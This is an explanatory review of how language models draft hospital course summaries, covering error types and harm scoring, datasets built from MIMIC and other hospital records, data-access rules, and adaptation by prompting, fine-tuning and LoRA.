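# Language models that write hospital course summaries: datasets, adaptation and clinical evidence

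## What a hospital course summary is and how it can go wrong

A clinician writes a discharge summary when a patient leaves hospital, mainly for the clinicians who take over the patient's care. Its narrative section, the hospital course, describes what happened during the stay and why. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can draft this section from the notes in the patient's record, and a clinician then edits and signs the draft. In December 2023, Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, offered its customers a test version of such a tool (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). Stanford Medicine has since run its own tool on a working ward.

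### The document and its readers

Much of a discharge summary consists of fields. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) lists the usual ones: patient and hospital details, diagnoses, medications, allergies and pathology results, alongside a "clinical summary", which is British hospitals' name for the narrative. A good summary also explains changes to the patient's medication and tells the next physician what to follow up. Templates in the electronic record can fill in several of the fields automatically, but they can't write the narrative, which is called the "brief hospital course" in the MIMIC datasets, a public collection of hospital records.

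In teaching hospitals, the summary is usually written by a resident, a physician still in specialist training. Its readers include family doctors, clinicians in nursing facilities, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients themselves, according to *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025). *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* (Chatterton, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the summary as the main communication tool between the physicians who treat a patient before and after discharge.

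These readers do not all want the same text. *What do readers need?* is based on interviews with 106 outpatient physicians in Germany, who asked for short, precise sentences, a clear structure and no abbreviations or empty phrases. In *Process evaluation of an integrated care pathway in geriatric rehabilitation*, however, physicians described some of the summaries they received as "too concise" and "of no use".

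The hospital course is the hard part of a discharge summary because it condenses many notes by many authors. The facts are spread across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results, and Goldsmith estimates that about 80% of such records is free text. Often no single clinician has seen the whole stay. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* that when several physicians have treated a patient in turn, the last one has to reconstruct the earlier events. Some hospitals spread the work over the stay. At NYU Langone Health in New York, clinicians keep a running hospital course that feeds into the discharge summary, and the hospital expects them to clean it up by the day of discharge. But a running text makes it easy to copy old material forward, and Small and colleagues describe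 hospital courses in general as increasingly long, redundant and inaccurate.

The last day adds difficulty because clinicians often decide in the final hours, after the earlier notes are complete, which drugs to restart, at what dose, and who will follow up on outstanding tests. These decisions are among the things the next clinician most needs to know.

### How good the clinicians' own summaries are

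Judging a machine's draft requires a human baseline, and summaries written by physicians often contain errors. Legault, Ostro and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents*, checked 90 summaries from three Canadian hospitals against the patients' charts. Every summary had a hospital course, and 13.3% of those courses contained inaccuracies. The discharge medication list was wrong more often, in 35.7% of the summaries that had one. Where the team had changed a drug, 15.9% of summaries gave no reason. The investigators deliberately chose residents in their first two months of residency, so these error rates are probably higher than those of experienced physicians.

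In a more recent study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), hospitalists (physicians who specialise in inpatient care) read the notes of 100 stays and listed every error in the narrative that the patient's own physician had written. They found an average of 1.82 errors per narrative, nearly half of them omissions, according to the journal version of the study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025). This figure is not directly comparable with the Canadian 13.3%, because Legault and colleagues marked each hospital course as accurate or not, while the UCSF team counted every error, including missing information, and merged the lists of two independent reviewers.

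At NYU Langone, physicians' hospital courses averaged 226 words, with wide variation. Small and colleagues gave residents three minutes to edit each one to meet a standard the hospital had written, which required it to be complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free. The residents changed 45% of the text on average, though much of the editing may have concerned style.

Some of the most serious gaps concern care that is unfinished at discharge. *A systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Schwarz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 studies of discharge letters and cites one in which the summaries mentioned only 16% of the tests whose results were still pending. Delay is another common fault. In the Canadian study, 30% of summaries took longer than 48 hours to dictate, and one family doctor commented: "received Aug 12 with discharge July 16 – useless!!" *Evaluating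 large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports an association between the absence of a summary and a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days, but wards that fail to produce summaries may also differ in other ways.

Estimates of how long a summary takes to write are rough. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, puts it at 15 to 30 minutes in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) timed the work directly in a randomised trial in Kyoto, and in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* they estimate about 446 seconds, or seven and a half minutes, for a physician working without a model. Those physicians were summarising simulated eye patients and could use a template and copy and paste, which helps explain the lower figure. Neither estimate separates the hospital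 course from the rest of the document. The longer estimate fits the results of a 2015 US survey of hospitalists, reported in *When are we too busy to summarize*, in which most respondents felt confident that they could write a high-quality summary but many said they were too busy to do it.

### What a language model does with the notes

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. To produce a draft, the hospital's software gives the model a set of instructions and the source notes, which are the parts of the record used as input. The software picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the draft is complete.

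The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, so a draft reflects both the patient's notes and the general patterns of medical writing. The two usually agree. But if the notes describe a patient who bled while taking a blood thinner, a sentence about a specialist's advice is a likely continuation even if no specialist saw the patient. The basic procedure doesn't check sentences against the chart, although developers can add such a check afterwards.

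A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and for several years it limited which patients researchers could study. Williams and colleagues planned their study around a version of GPT-4 with a window of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. They excluded 4,831 stays because the notes exceeded 31,000 tokens, and kept 6,189. A version with a 128,000-token window became available before they generated the drafts, but after they had chosen their patients. The results describe stays of three to six days with fairly compact records.

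The longest records did not fit even in a 128,000-token context window, so Goldsmith's system cut the notes into five overlapping chunks and had GPT-4 remove the repetition from each before summarising them. The Epic tool that NYU Langone tested on stays from December 2023 used GPT-3.5 to summarise each note, then GPT-4 to combine those summaries by day and extract what had changed from one day to the next. Small and colleagues say that summarising summaries in this way frequently put events in the wrong order, and that newer models have context windows long enough to make it unnecessary.

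### Omission, inaccuracy and hallucination

Most studies sort the faults in a summary into three types, which an invented case can illustrate. A 76-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. He comes into hospital with pneumonia. On day 3 he starts to bleed from a stomach ulcer, and the team stops the apixaban. The bleeding settles after treatment. On day 6 the team restarts the drug, sends him home and asks his family doctor to check his blood count within a week.

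- **Omission:** clinically relevant information is in the source notes and missing from the summary. The text says that the team stopped apixaban on day 3 and never mentions the restart. His family doctor may conclude that he should stay off it.
- **Inaccuracy:** the summary states information from the source notes wrongly. The text says that the team stopped apixaban on day 1.
- **Hallucination:** a statement has no basis in the source notes. The text says that a cardiologist reviewed him and recommended a lower dose, when no cardiologist came.

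The omission is the hardest of these to catch because every sentence in the faulty summary is true. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing, and a clinician checking the draft has to know the record well enough to notice. Errors like the one in the example are also common. *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital* cites a systematic review in which nearly half of adult and elderly patients had medication errors or unintended discrepancies after a hospital stay.

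All three definitions depend on the source notes, so they can give misleading results for decisions made on the last day. Stanford's tool produced its drafts at midnight from all the physician notes signed by then, according to the conference abstract *MedAgentBrief*. If the team decided to restart the apixaban the next morning, the draft would lack the most important fact for the family doctor, yet it would have omitted nothing from its source notes. If a physician instead wrote about the restart from memory before anyone had documented it, a reviewer with only the earlier notes would have to call the statement a hallucination. This may partly explain why reviewers at UCSF found an average of 0.31 hallucinations in each physician-written narrative.

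Studies also define these errors differently. "Confabulation-free" in the NYU standard means free of erroneous entries as well as invented ones, and the Kyoto trial counted any factually incorrect text as a hallucination. The wrong stopping date would be an inaccuracy in the San Francisco study but a hallucination in the Kyoto trial, so hallucination rates from different studies are often not comparable.

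### The potential-harm scale

Counting errors gives a wrong date the same weight as a missing blood thinner. Williams and colleagues therefore asked reviewers to score the harm that each error could cause, and then to score the narrative as a whole. They adapted a scale that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) had developed to record harm that actually happened.

| Score | Potential for |
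|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience, such as mild and passing anxiety, pain or discomfort |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary injury |
| 4 | Permanent harm: lifelong injury or a lasting susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The wrong stopping date would probably score 0 or 1. The missing restart could score 4 or more, since a stroke can disable a patient for life. In the 100 physician-written narratives at UCSF, the average error scored 1.34, and omissions scored higher (1.74) than inaccuracies (0.97) or hallucinations (1.00). All five errors that scored 4 or above were omissions.

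Averages on this scale can mislead because the scores are ranks, and the step from 3 to 4 is much more serious than the step from 0 to 1. If nine narratives are harmless (0) and one could cause permanent harm (4), the mean is 0.4, which sounds negligible. The number of errors scored 4 or higher is often more informative. The scale also doesn't rate likelihood separately, so a reviewer has to use a single score for both the severity of a stroke and the remote chance of it happening. Stanford's pilot asked physicians about severity and likelihood separately.

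### What each kind of evidence can answer

Automatic scores are the easiest evidence to collect. They measure how closely a draft resembles the reference summary, which is the one the clinician wrote. That summary has errors of its own, so a draft can match it closely and still be wrong. Fact-by-fact audits check whether the record supports each statement in a draft. Physicians who have read the whole record are needed to find what a draft left out and judge how much it matters.

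Blinded reviews, in which clinicians do not know who or what wrote a summary, can show whether they rate a model's draft as highly as a colleague's work. A related test is whether they would sign the draft. Because a hospital sends out the edited version, other studies measure how much clinicians change and which errors remain, including those missed because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Only live use can show whether busy clinicians keep using the drafts for their own patients and whether doing so saves them time.

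## How datasets are built from hospital records

To train a model on this task, or to score its drafts automatically, researchers need pairs of texts. Each pair contains the input that the model reads and the target, which is the hospital course that a clinician wrote for the same patient and serves as the reference summary. Hospitals already produce these pairs through ordinary care, but researchers have to extract them from records that clinicians wrote for other purposes.

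The most important choice in building a dataset is what the model receives as input. Some datasets use the notes that clinicians wrote during the stay. Others, including the two main datasets built on MIMIC-IV, use the discharge summary with the hospital course removed, which makes the task much easier.

### The MIMIC records

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) contains records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get them through PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIMIC-III has notes from the stay itself, but only from intensive care. One admission in MIMIC-III has 1,233 notes. MIMIC-IV covers the whole hospital but has fewer types of notes. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues,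 2023) provides 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, along with 2.3 million radiology reports.

That collection has no admission notes, daily progress notes or specialist consult notes, which physicians use to write a hospital course. One derived dataset's page also lists nursing notes, but MIMIC's own documentation lists only discharge summaries and radiology reports. The lack of these notes is probably the main reason datasets built on MIMIC-IV use the rest of the discharge summary as input.

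Before releasing the notes, Johnson and colleagues had to remove anything that could identify a patient. They ran a set of hand-written rules and a neural network over the text and put three underscores in place of anything either one flagged. In earlier work on radiology reports, the method caught 99.9% of identifiers, and a manual review of discharge summaries found none left.

The deletions include dates, so a reader often can't tell how many days passed between two events. In the invented case of the man with the bleeding ulcer, the text might show that the team stopped his apixaban but not on which day. This makes the data poorly suited to catching timing errors like the Epic tool's.

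### From raw summaries to pairs

*A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization with Adapted Large Language Models* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIMIC-IV-BHC, a dataset built from the 331,794 summaries. The dataset's PhysioNet page, *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025), describes the steps used to build it.

First, a program searches each summary for the heading "Brief Hospital Course" using a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. The text from that heading up to the next one becomes the target, and the rest of the summary becomes the input. Summaries without the heading are excluded. The method depends on physicians using the same headings, and the team found them consistent enough. Where headings vary, the program misses hospital courses written under a different heading, and if it doesn't recognize the next heading,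 it includes part of the following section in the target.

The team then discarded every hospital course shorter than 100 characters. They also discarded every summary without a "Sex" field, so that later studies could compare results for men and women. These rules left 270,033 pairs, a loss of about 19%.

The program also removed extra spaces, symbols and line breaks, and rewrote each heading in capitals inside angle brackets. Removing line breaks may make it harder for a model to learn the layout of some hospital courses, which go through the patient's problems one at a time under short headings. In *Yale at "Discharge Me!"*, Socrates, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported this layout in summaries from the cardiac service.

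To check the result, the team read 100 randomly drawn pairs, and clinicians reviewed 30 and reported no quality problems. This is reassuring only about gross failures, because even if one pair in ten were faulty, a random sample of 30 would contain no faulty pairs about 4% of the time. The checks also covered only the processing and did not establish whether each hospital course described the stay accurately. The physicians' own error rates suggest that many contain some inaccuracies.

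Inputs in MIMIC-IV-BHC average 2,267 tokens (roughly 1,700 words), and targets average 564 tokens (roughly 420 words). Aali and colleagues used only a small part of the data for their own experiments. They sorted pairs into three groups by input length and drew 2,000 training pairs and 100 test pairs for each group.

| Input length (tokens) | Average input | Average hospital course |
|---|---|---|
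| Up to 1,024 | 711 | 104 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1,471 | 148 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,496 | 225 |

The hospital courses in all three groups are far shorter than the whole dataset's average of 564 tokens. The only published length limit is a minimum, which can't explain the gap, and the narrow spread within each group suggests that the team also applied a maximum. Results from this benchmark therefore describe short hospital courses. The 30 stays that clinicians later rated came from the group with the shortest inputs, so those ratings concern records of about 530 words.

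### When the input is the notes from the stay

*What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLINSUM, a dataset from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. It covers 109,726 admissions between 2010 and 2014 and contains about two million notes. The input for each admission consists of its admission notes, daily progress notes and consult notes. On clinicians' advice, the team left out nursing notes, social work notes and radiology reports, reasoning that physicians' notes already contain the important findings from reports.

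The average CLINSUM input has 11,839 tokens and the average target has 262, so a model has to shorten the text by a factor of about 45. In MIMIC-IV-BHC, the factor is four. The two teams counted tokens with different software, but that explains little of the difference.

Adams and colleagues also filtered by length, excluding admissions whose notes totaled more than 20,000 tokens (fewer than one in ten) or were shorter than the hospital course. They dropped hospital courses under 25 characters or over 500 tokens, reasoning that the program had probably extracted these incorrectly. The upper limits make the data easier to handle, but they also remove some of the long, complicated stays for which a physician would most want help. The average hospital course in MIMIC-IV-BHC would exceed the 500-token limit. The averages for CLINSUM seem to describe the dataset before these exclusions, because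 the standard deviation of input length is 21,507 tokens, which is impossible if no input exceeds 20,000.

The team's analysis gives a good idea of what a physician has to do to write a hospital course:

- **Selection.** The notes for an average admission mention 265 different medical concepts, such as disorders, drugs and procedures. The hospital course mentions 26.
- **Reading widely.** Someone who reads the notes in date order has to get through 80% of them, on average, to meet every relevant concept. Starting from the most recent note helps only a little (73%).
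- **Ignoring repetition.** With so much text copied forward, 23% of the sentences in the notes exactly repeat an earlier one. In news articles repetition is a good sign of importance. Here, a standard method that picks the most central sentences did barely better than picking at random.
- **Reorganising.** The notes follow the calendar, while most hospital courses go problem by problem.

The opening line of a hospital course gives the patient's age, history and reason for coming in, and physicians typically copy it from an earlier note. They mostly rewrite the rest, and 89% of the fragments that the hospital course shares with the notes are only one or two words long.

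CLINSUM contains information that could identify patients, so Adams and colleagues could not release it. Other researchers who want to use notes from the stay can use MIMIC-III, which is restricted to intensive care. Many patients move from intensive care to an ordinary ward before they go home, and the discharge summary covers those days too. If the ward notes are missing, the target summary will contain events that are not in the model's input. Researchers still build on MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) released a set of labelled statements from hospital courses for evaluating long clinical texts.

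### A torn spleen: one pair from MIMIC-IV-BHC

Aali and colleagues print extracts from one pair, which show how much the rest of a discharge summary can reveal. The patient, a woman with mild asthma and an underactive thyroid, had a polyp removed during a routine colonoscopy in the morning. She then came under the care of the surgical service with a splenic laceration (a tear in the spleen). The target begins by describing her admission after the colonoscopy.

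The input opens with information that a team would have on the first day: the main complaint, the events of that morning, the patient's past illnesses, an examination, blood results and her usual medicines. But it continues with sections that the physician fills in at the end of the stay. These list her discharge diagnosis as "splenic laceration", her disposition as "home" and her condition as clear-headed and alert. The discharge instructions, addressed to the patient, explain that she was in intensive care for monitoring. The field for major procedures contains "none".

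A model could write a respectable hospital course from these sections alone: a woman tore her spleen after a colonoscopy, was observed in intensive care, needed no major procedure and went home in good condition. It would not have to work out any of this from the record of her care, because a physician had already established the diagnosis and outcome and written a short account of the stay for the patient.

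The discharge instructions are an especially strong clue to the hospital course because physicians may well write them after it and partly from it. Socrates and colleagues assumed this order when they built a separate system that writes discharge instructions from the finished hospital course. MIMIC-IV-BHC instead uses the discharge instructions as input and the hospital course as the target, so a model can reconstruct the target from text that may paraphrase it.

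A good score on MIMIC-IV-BHC therefore shows that a model can condense a nearly finished discharge summary into a narrative in the right style. It doesn't show whether the model can find the important facts among dozens of notes, put them in order, or distinguish the final diagnosis from first-day suspicions. It also doesn't show whether a draft would capture decisions from the last hours of the stay, because the physician has already recorded many of them in the input. In the apixaban case, a discharge medication list that includes the drug would show that the team had restarted it, but a tool that drafts overnight, like Stanford's, doesn't have that list.

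### How "Discharge Me!" works

In 2024 a Stanford-led group ran a public competition called "Discharge Me!", in which 16 teams submitted systems to generate two sections of the discharge summary, the hospital course and the discharge instructions. As in MIMIC-IV-BHC, the main input is the same discharge summary that the target text comes from.

*Discharge Me* (Xu, 2024) combined MIMIC-IV-Note with records from the same hospital's emergency department. It included an admission only if the patient had come in through the emergency department and had at least one radiology report, and the discharge summary contained both target sections. The data also included the emergency department's diagnosis codes and a short statement of the patient's complaint. This selection produced 109,168 admissions, split into 68,785 for training, 14,719 for validation (checking a system during development) and two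 test sets of 14,702 and 10,962.

The organisers extracted the hospital course using text patterns that looked for section headings and line breaks. The discharge instructions were simpler to extract because they usually come at the end. The organisers discarded any admission in which either section had fewer than ten words (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*).

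Participants could already download the data from which the test sets were drawn, including the answers. The organisers therefore released the second test set only in April 2024, close to the deadline, and based the final ranking on 250 of its cases without revealing which ones. They acknowledge that this still relied on participants following the rules. For a separate review by clinicians, they chose summaries of a manageable length, which may have excluded complex hospital stays.

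Teams could choose which parts of the summary to use. Liu, Nicolson and colleagues (2024), in *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024*, used only the sections before the hospital course, such as the history, the examination and the main test results. Socrates and colleagues did the same. This excludes the discharge diagnosis and instructions, which reveal so much in the case of the torn spleen. Xu and colleagues warn that sections after the hospital course might not exist yet when a clinician writes it. They asked teams to justify using those sections but found this hard to enforce, so two systems on the same leaderboard may have worked from quite different information.

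Even the earlier sections reflect a physician's choices. Liu and colleagues state that they assume these sections are already complete when the model starts. Their experiments suggest that performance depends heavily on these sections. Adding the radiology reports made the input over 50% longer but did not improve the results. Liu and colleagues suggest that the summary already includes the imaging findings that matter. Models given only the radiology reports scored about 20 out of 100 overall, compared with 29 for the team's best system using the summary.

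The bluntest criticism comes from Socrates and colleagues, who finished second in the competition. They argue that the task has "limited clinical validity" because a physician has to write the preceding text, and does much of the summarising in the process. They instead tried having GPT-3.5 (a model from before 2025) write hospital courses from coded data alone, such as diagnoses, laboratory values and drugs, but it did considerably worse. Their objection seems fair if the competition is read as a test of automation. It matters less if a hospital only wants a tool to write the last missing section, provided that the other sections are ready by then.

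| | CLINSUM | MIMIC-IV-BHC | "Discharge Me!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Columbia, New York | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston |
| Hospital courses | 109,726 | 270,033 | 109,168 |
| Main input | Admission, progress and consult notes | Rest of the same discharge summary | Rest of the same discharge summary |
| Limits on the target | 25 characters to 500 tokens | At least 100 characters | At least 10 words |
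| Who can use it | The research team | Approved PhysioNet users | Approved PhysioNet users |

### Models that may have seen the test

Test results can mislead if the answers were in the model's training data. This is a concern for Clinical-T5-Large, a 2023 model that both Aali's team and the Yale team used in their experiments. According to Socrates and colleagues, its developers trained it from scratch on notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Both teams' test sets come from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, so the training data may well have contained the full text of some test cases, including the hospital course. Neither team reports checking for this overlap, which remains unconfirmed.

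The effect on the results is also unclear. Clinical-T5-Large was the smallest model Aali and colleagues tried, and it performed surprisingly well after fine-tuning. They suggest that its extensive training on medical text could be the reason, but training on the test cases would have the same effect. However, Socrates and colleagues got slightly better scores from BioBART, which learned medical language from research abstracts, than from Clinical-T5-Large. That model accepts only 512 tokens of input, which may have cancelled out any advantage.

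If researchers split the data by admission, the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. MIMIC-IV-Note has more than two discharge summaries per patient on average, and much of a patient's history carries over from one stay to the next. This overlap should matter little for the MIMIC-IV-BHC benchmark, which draws a few thousand pairs from 270,033. It could matter more for "Discharge Me!", which has 68,785 training cases, unless the organisers kept each patient's admissions together, which their account does not mention.

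Test answers can also end up in later training sets. The Yale team pooled and reshuffled the training, validation and first test sets, which gave it 14,690 more summaries for training. The final ranking used the second test set, which the model had not trained on. But the model's scores on the first test set will be inflated, because its training data included summaries from that set.

### Who may use the data, and with which models

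Access to MIMIC notes is free but controlled. Researchers must register as credentialed users, complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement. The agreement restricts the data to scientific research, forbids sharing access and requires anyone who publishes results to make the code available.

The ban on sharing complicates the use of commercial models, which normally requires sending the text to the company that runs the model. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API. It suggested using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, or Anthropic's Claude instead. On Azure, researchers had to opt out of letting Microsoft staff review their submissions. Aali and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Azure, and the Yale team ran GPT-3.5 through it.

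The current policy, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is stricter in tone and no longer recommends any company. PhysioNet strongly advises researchers to run models on machines they control. Researchers who use a cloud service are responsible for making sure that it retains no data, does not train on the text and lets no employee read it. PhysioNet warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service can still keep copies in logs or temporary storage.

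These rules affect what other scientists can reproduce. A team can download an open model and test it on MIMIC without sending the notes anywhere, but testing the newest commercial model requires a suitable contract and some trust in the provider. The rules also help testing because they should keep MIMIC notes off the open web, where companies collect much of their training text, though outsiders can't verify that no notes have ended up in that text.

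Restrictions on the data also extend to the datasets and models researchers make from it. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) treats these as sensitive and asks researchers to share them under the same agreement as the original notes. Aali and colleagues accordingly offer their fine-tuned models only to approved MIMIC users, but Liu and colleagues describe theirs as openly available.

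### Beyond one Boston hospital

MIMIC-IV-BHC and "Discharge Me!" both draw on the same Boston hospital, so good results on the two are not independent evidence that a system will work elsewhere. MIMIC-IV's notes date from 2008 to 2019 and reflect the headings, templates and habits of that hospital. Even there, Socrates and colleagues found that hospital courses varied widely in length and format, including between summaries from the same service, and they think this hurt their models' scores. A model that has learned one hospital's conventions might score lower at another for reasons unrelated to medicine, or produce drafts that physicians there find odd.

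Landes and colleagues assembled a newer collection from the University of Illinois Hospital in Chicago, with 607,872 notes from 11,001 admissions, or about 55 per admission. It includes progress notes, radiology reports and heart tracings, and unlike MIMIC-III, it isn't confined to intensive care. It would be a more realistic test than any of the public datasets, but it is private and, like CLINSUM and the MIMIC collections, limited to English notes from the United States.

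The Chicago data also show why researchers have preferred shorter inputs. Landes and colleagues wanted to link every sentence in a generated summary to its source in the notes, so they represented the meaning of each sentence as a graph and matched the graphs across documents. The volume of text caused serious performance problems, and they generated 133 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III but only five from the Chicago records.

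## How language models are adapted to the task

Developers can adapt a general language model to write hospital course summaries by changing its prompt or by training it further on pairs of source notes and reference summaries. Changing the prompt is quick, and a clinician can read and correct the instructions. Further training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and requires a dataset such as MIMIC-IV-BHC. Most published comparisons help explain these methods, but they used models released before 2025 and so are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

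### Prompts and templates

The simplest method is a bare prompt. As a baseline, Aali and colleagues gave their models the patient's text with little more than the words "brief hospital course". This prompt doesn't specify how long the summary should be, who will read it or what to include, so a model may produce a list instead of a narrative, or add explanations that a clinician then has to delete.

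An instruction prompt removes some of this guesswork. *OmitEHR* (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a hospital physician, write a "Brief Hospital Course" from the notes supplied and add nothing else. The prompt sets the form of the draft but leaves the choice of content to the model. It doesn't mention medication changes, for example, so whether the draft explains why a team stopped a drug depends on the model.

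Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, also prescribed the layout. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a form with a field for each of the most common headings in MIMIC-III's discharge summaries. A form makes drafts consistent, but an empty field may also lead a model to write something when the notes contain nothing on the subject.

Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five hospitals in London, based its template on how its physicians work. Goldsmith's team watched resident physicians complete discharge summaries and recorded which documents they opened, in what order, and what information they took from each. Residents, data scientists and engineers then designed the prompt over three rounds, guided by the Royal College of Physicians' recommendations. The template covers two sections, the clinical summary and "plan and requested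 actions".

Several of the changes concerned the input. After the first round, the team left out nursing notes and other entries the residents considered uninformative. They also removed every existing discharge summary from the record because the model could have copied from it. In the prompt, they instructed the model to spell out medical abbreviations. They also had to adjust the content filter, because its default setting blocked prompts it classified as violent.

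The main advantage of a template is control, since physicians can change a line and see the effect without retraining the model. Imperial's version also kept the notes private, because GPT-4 ran inside the hospital group's secure data environment and was not trained on the notes. The hospital has less control over the model itself, because vendors replace their models and a prompt that works well with one version may work differently with the next.

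A template also can't make up for gaps in the notes. According to Goldsmith, physicians rarely record that they have completed a task, so the model has to infer which actions are still outstanding and often gets this wrong. Specialists' telephone advice may not appear in the notes. When two specialties had left conflicting plans, the model sometimes failed to reconcile them into one plan. For three of the nine test cases, the reviewing residents said they would need to consult the team that had treated the patient.

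Residents were more willing to sign the drafts after the first round of changes. However, the team had changed the notes, the prompt and the rating options at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Worked examples in the prompt

In-context learning adds one or more worked examples to the prompt, usually before the patient's own notes, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each example pairs a set of notes with its hospital course, so the most likely continuation after the patient's notes is a hospital course in the same style. An example can convey things that are hard to put into an instruction, such as how much detail a particular department expects.

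Aali and colleagues included one example in the prompt, a pair chosen at random from the training data. Rodrigues and Lopes also used one example, a randomly chosen admission that was the same for every patient. At Imperial, four residents each picked the best case from the first round, and all four cases went into the prompt. Examples chosen by physicians are probably better than random ones, but none of these studies compared the two.

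The main drawback of including examples in the prompt is the length they add. One average example more than doubles the length of the prompt, even in the group with the shortest inputs in Aali's benchmark. For records the size of CLINSUM's, four examples would add about 48,000 tokens, which the hospital would pay to process for every patient. Rodrigues and Lopes could not give GPT-3.5 even one example, because two sets of notes often exceeded its window of 16,384 tokens.

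Each example is also another patient's record, so it needs the same protection as the notes, and details from it could end up in the wrong patient's draft. Errors in the examples matter too. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) tested GPT-4 with five examples on summaries addressed to patients. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary with the original examples and 0.40 with cleaned examples, a difference the researchers considered marginal.

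### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the process that produced the model, but with hospital records. The software presents the source notes and then the reference summary, one token at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for the token that the clinician actually wrote, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as maximising this sum over all training pairs:

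Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source notes, yₜ is the token at position t in the reference summary, and the other y's are the tokens before it. The sum is highest when the model gives a high probability to every token the clinicians wrote.

After training on enough pairs, the model learns the hospital's conventions, such as the standard opening line and the division into problems, without any examples in the prompt. Even a small model can do this. Liu and colleagues retrained all 447 million weights of PRIMERA, and it scored slightly higher in automatic tests than models over 15 times its size that they had tuned with a lighter method. A hospital can run a model this small on its own machines.

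Fine-tuning also works when combined with a template. Tang, Zhang and Dinh (2024), in *IgnitionInnovators at "Discharge Me!"*, trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on prompts that set out the structure of the hospital course: the initial presentation, the treatment of each condition, and the issues left for the next clinician. Under each heading they added guiding questions, such as what the key diagnoses were. Scores were modestly higher than when the model was trained without instructions.

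Tang and colleagues' model also tended to write drafts of similar length, a typical weakness, although the reference hospital courses in the test set ranged from 22 to 2,439 words. This may be partly because they trained it only on discharge summaries of medium length in the most common format. A model trained this way is likely to do worst on long, unusual stays.

Repetition is another common fault. Rodrigues and Lopes found that their open models often repeated information. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency in Llama 3 and tried other ways of choosing each token, but these did not improve the overall scores.

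Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 65-billion-parameter model requires more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter. The weight itself takes up two of those bytes, and most of the others store values used to calculate how to change it.

### Low-rank fine-tuning on a compressed model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

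W′ = W + BA

where W′ is the adapted matrix and B and A are two much smaller matrices. Only B and A change during training. Their shared dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers they contain.

Each weight matrix in the attention layers of Llama 2 13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, so it contains about 26.2 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Each contains 40,960 numbers, so the software trains 81,920 in total, about 0.3% of the number in the original matrix. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used rank 8 with this model. In practice, developers also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor, which was 4 in that study.

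This saving limits what training can change, because A reduces the 5,120 numbers that reach this part of the model to eight, and B expands those eight back to 5,120. Training can therefore change the output of the matrix in only eight independent ways. Hu and colleagues argue that adapting a model to a new task seldom needs more, and even rank 1 or 2 was enough for the tasks they tried with GPT-3. They set B to zero at the start, so training begins from the original model.

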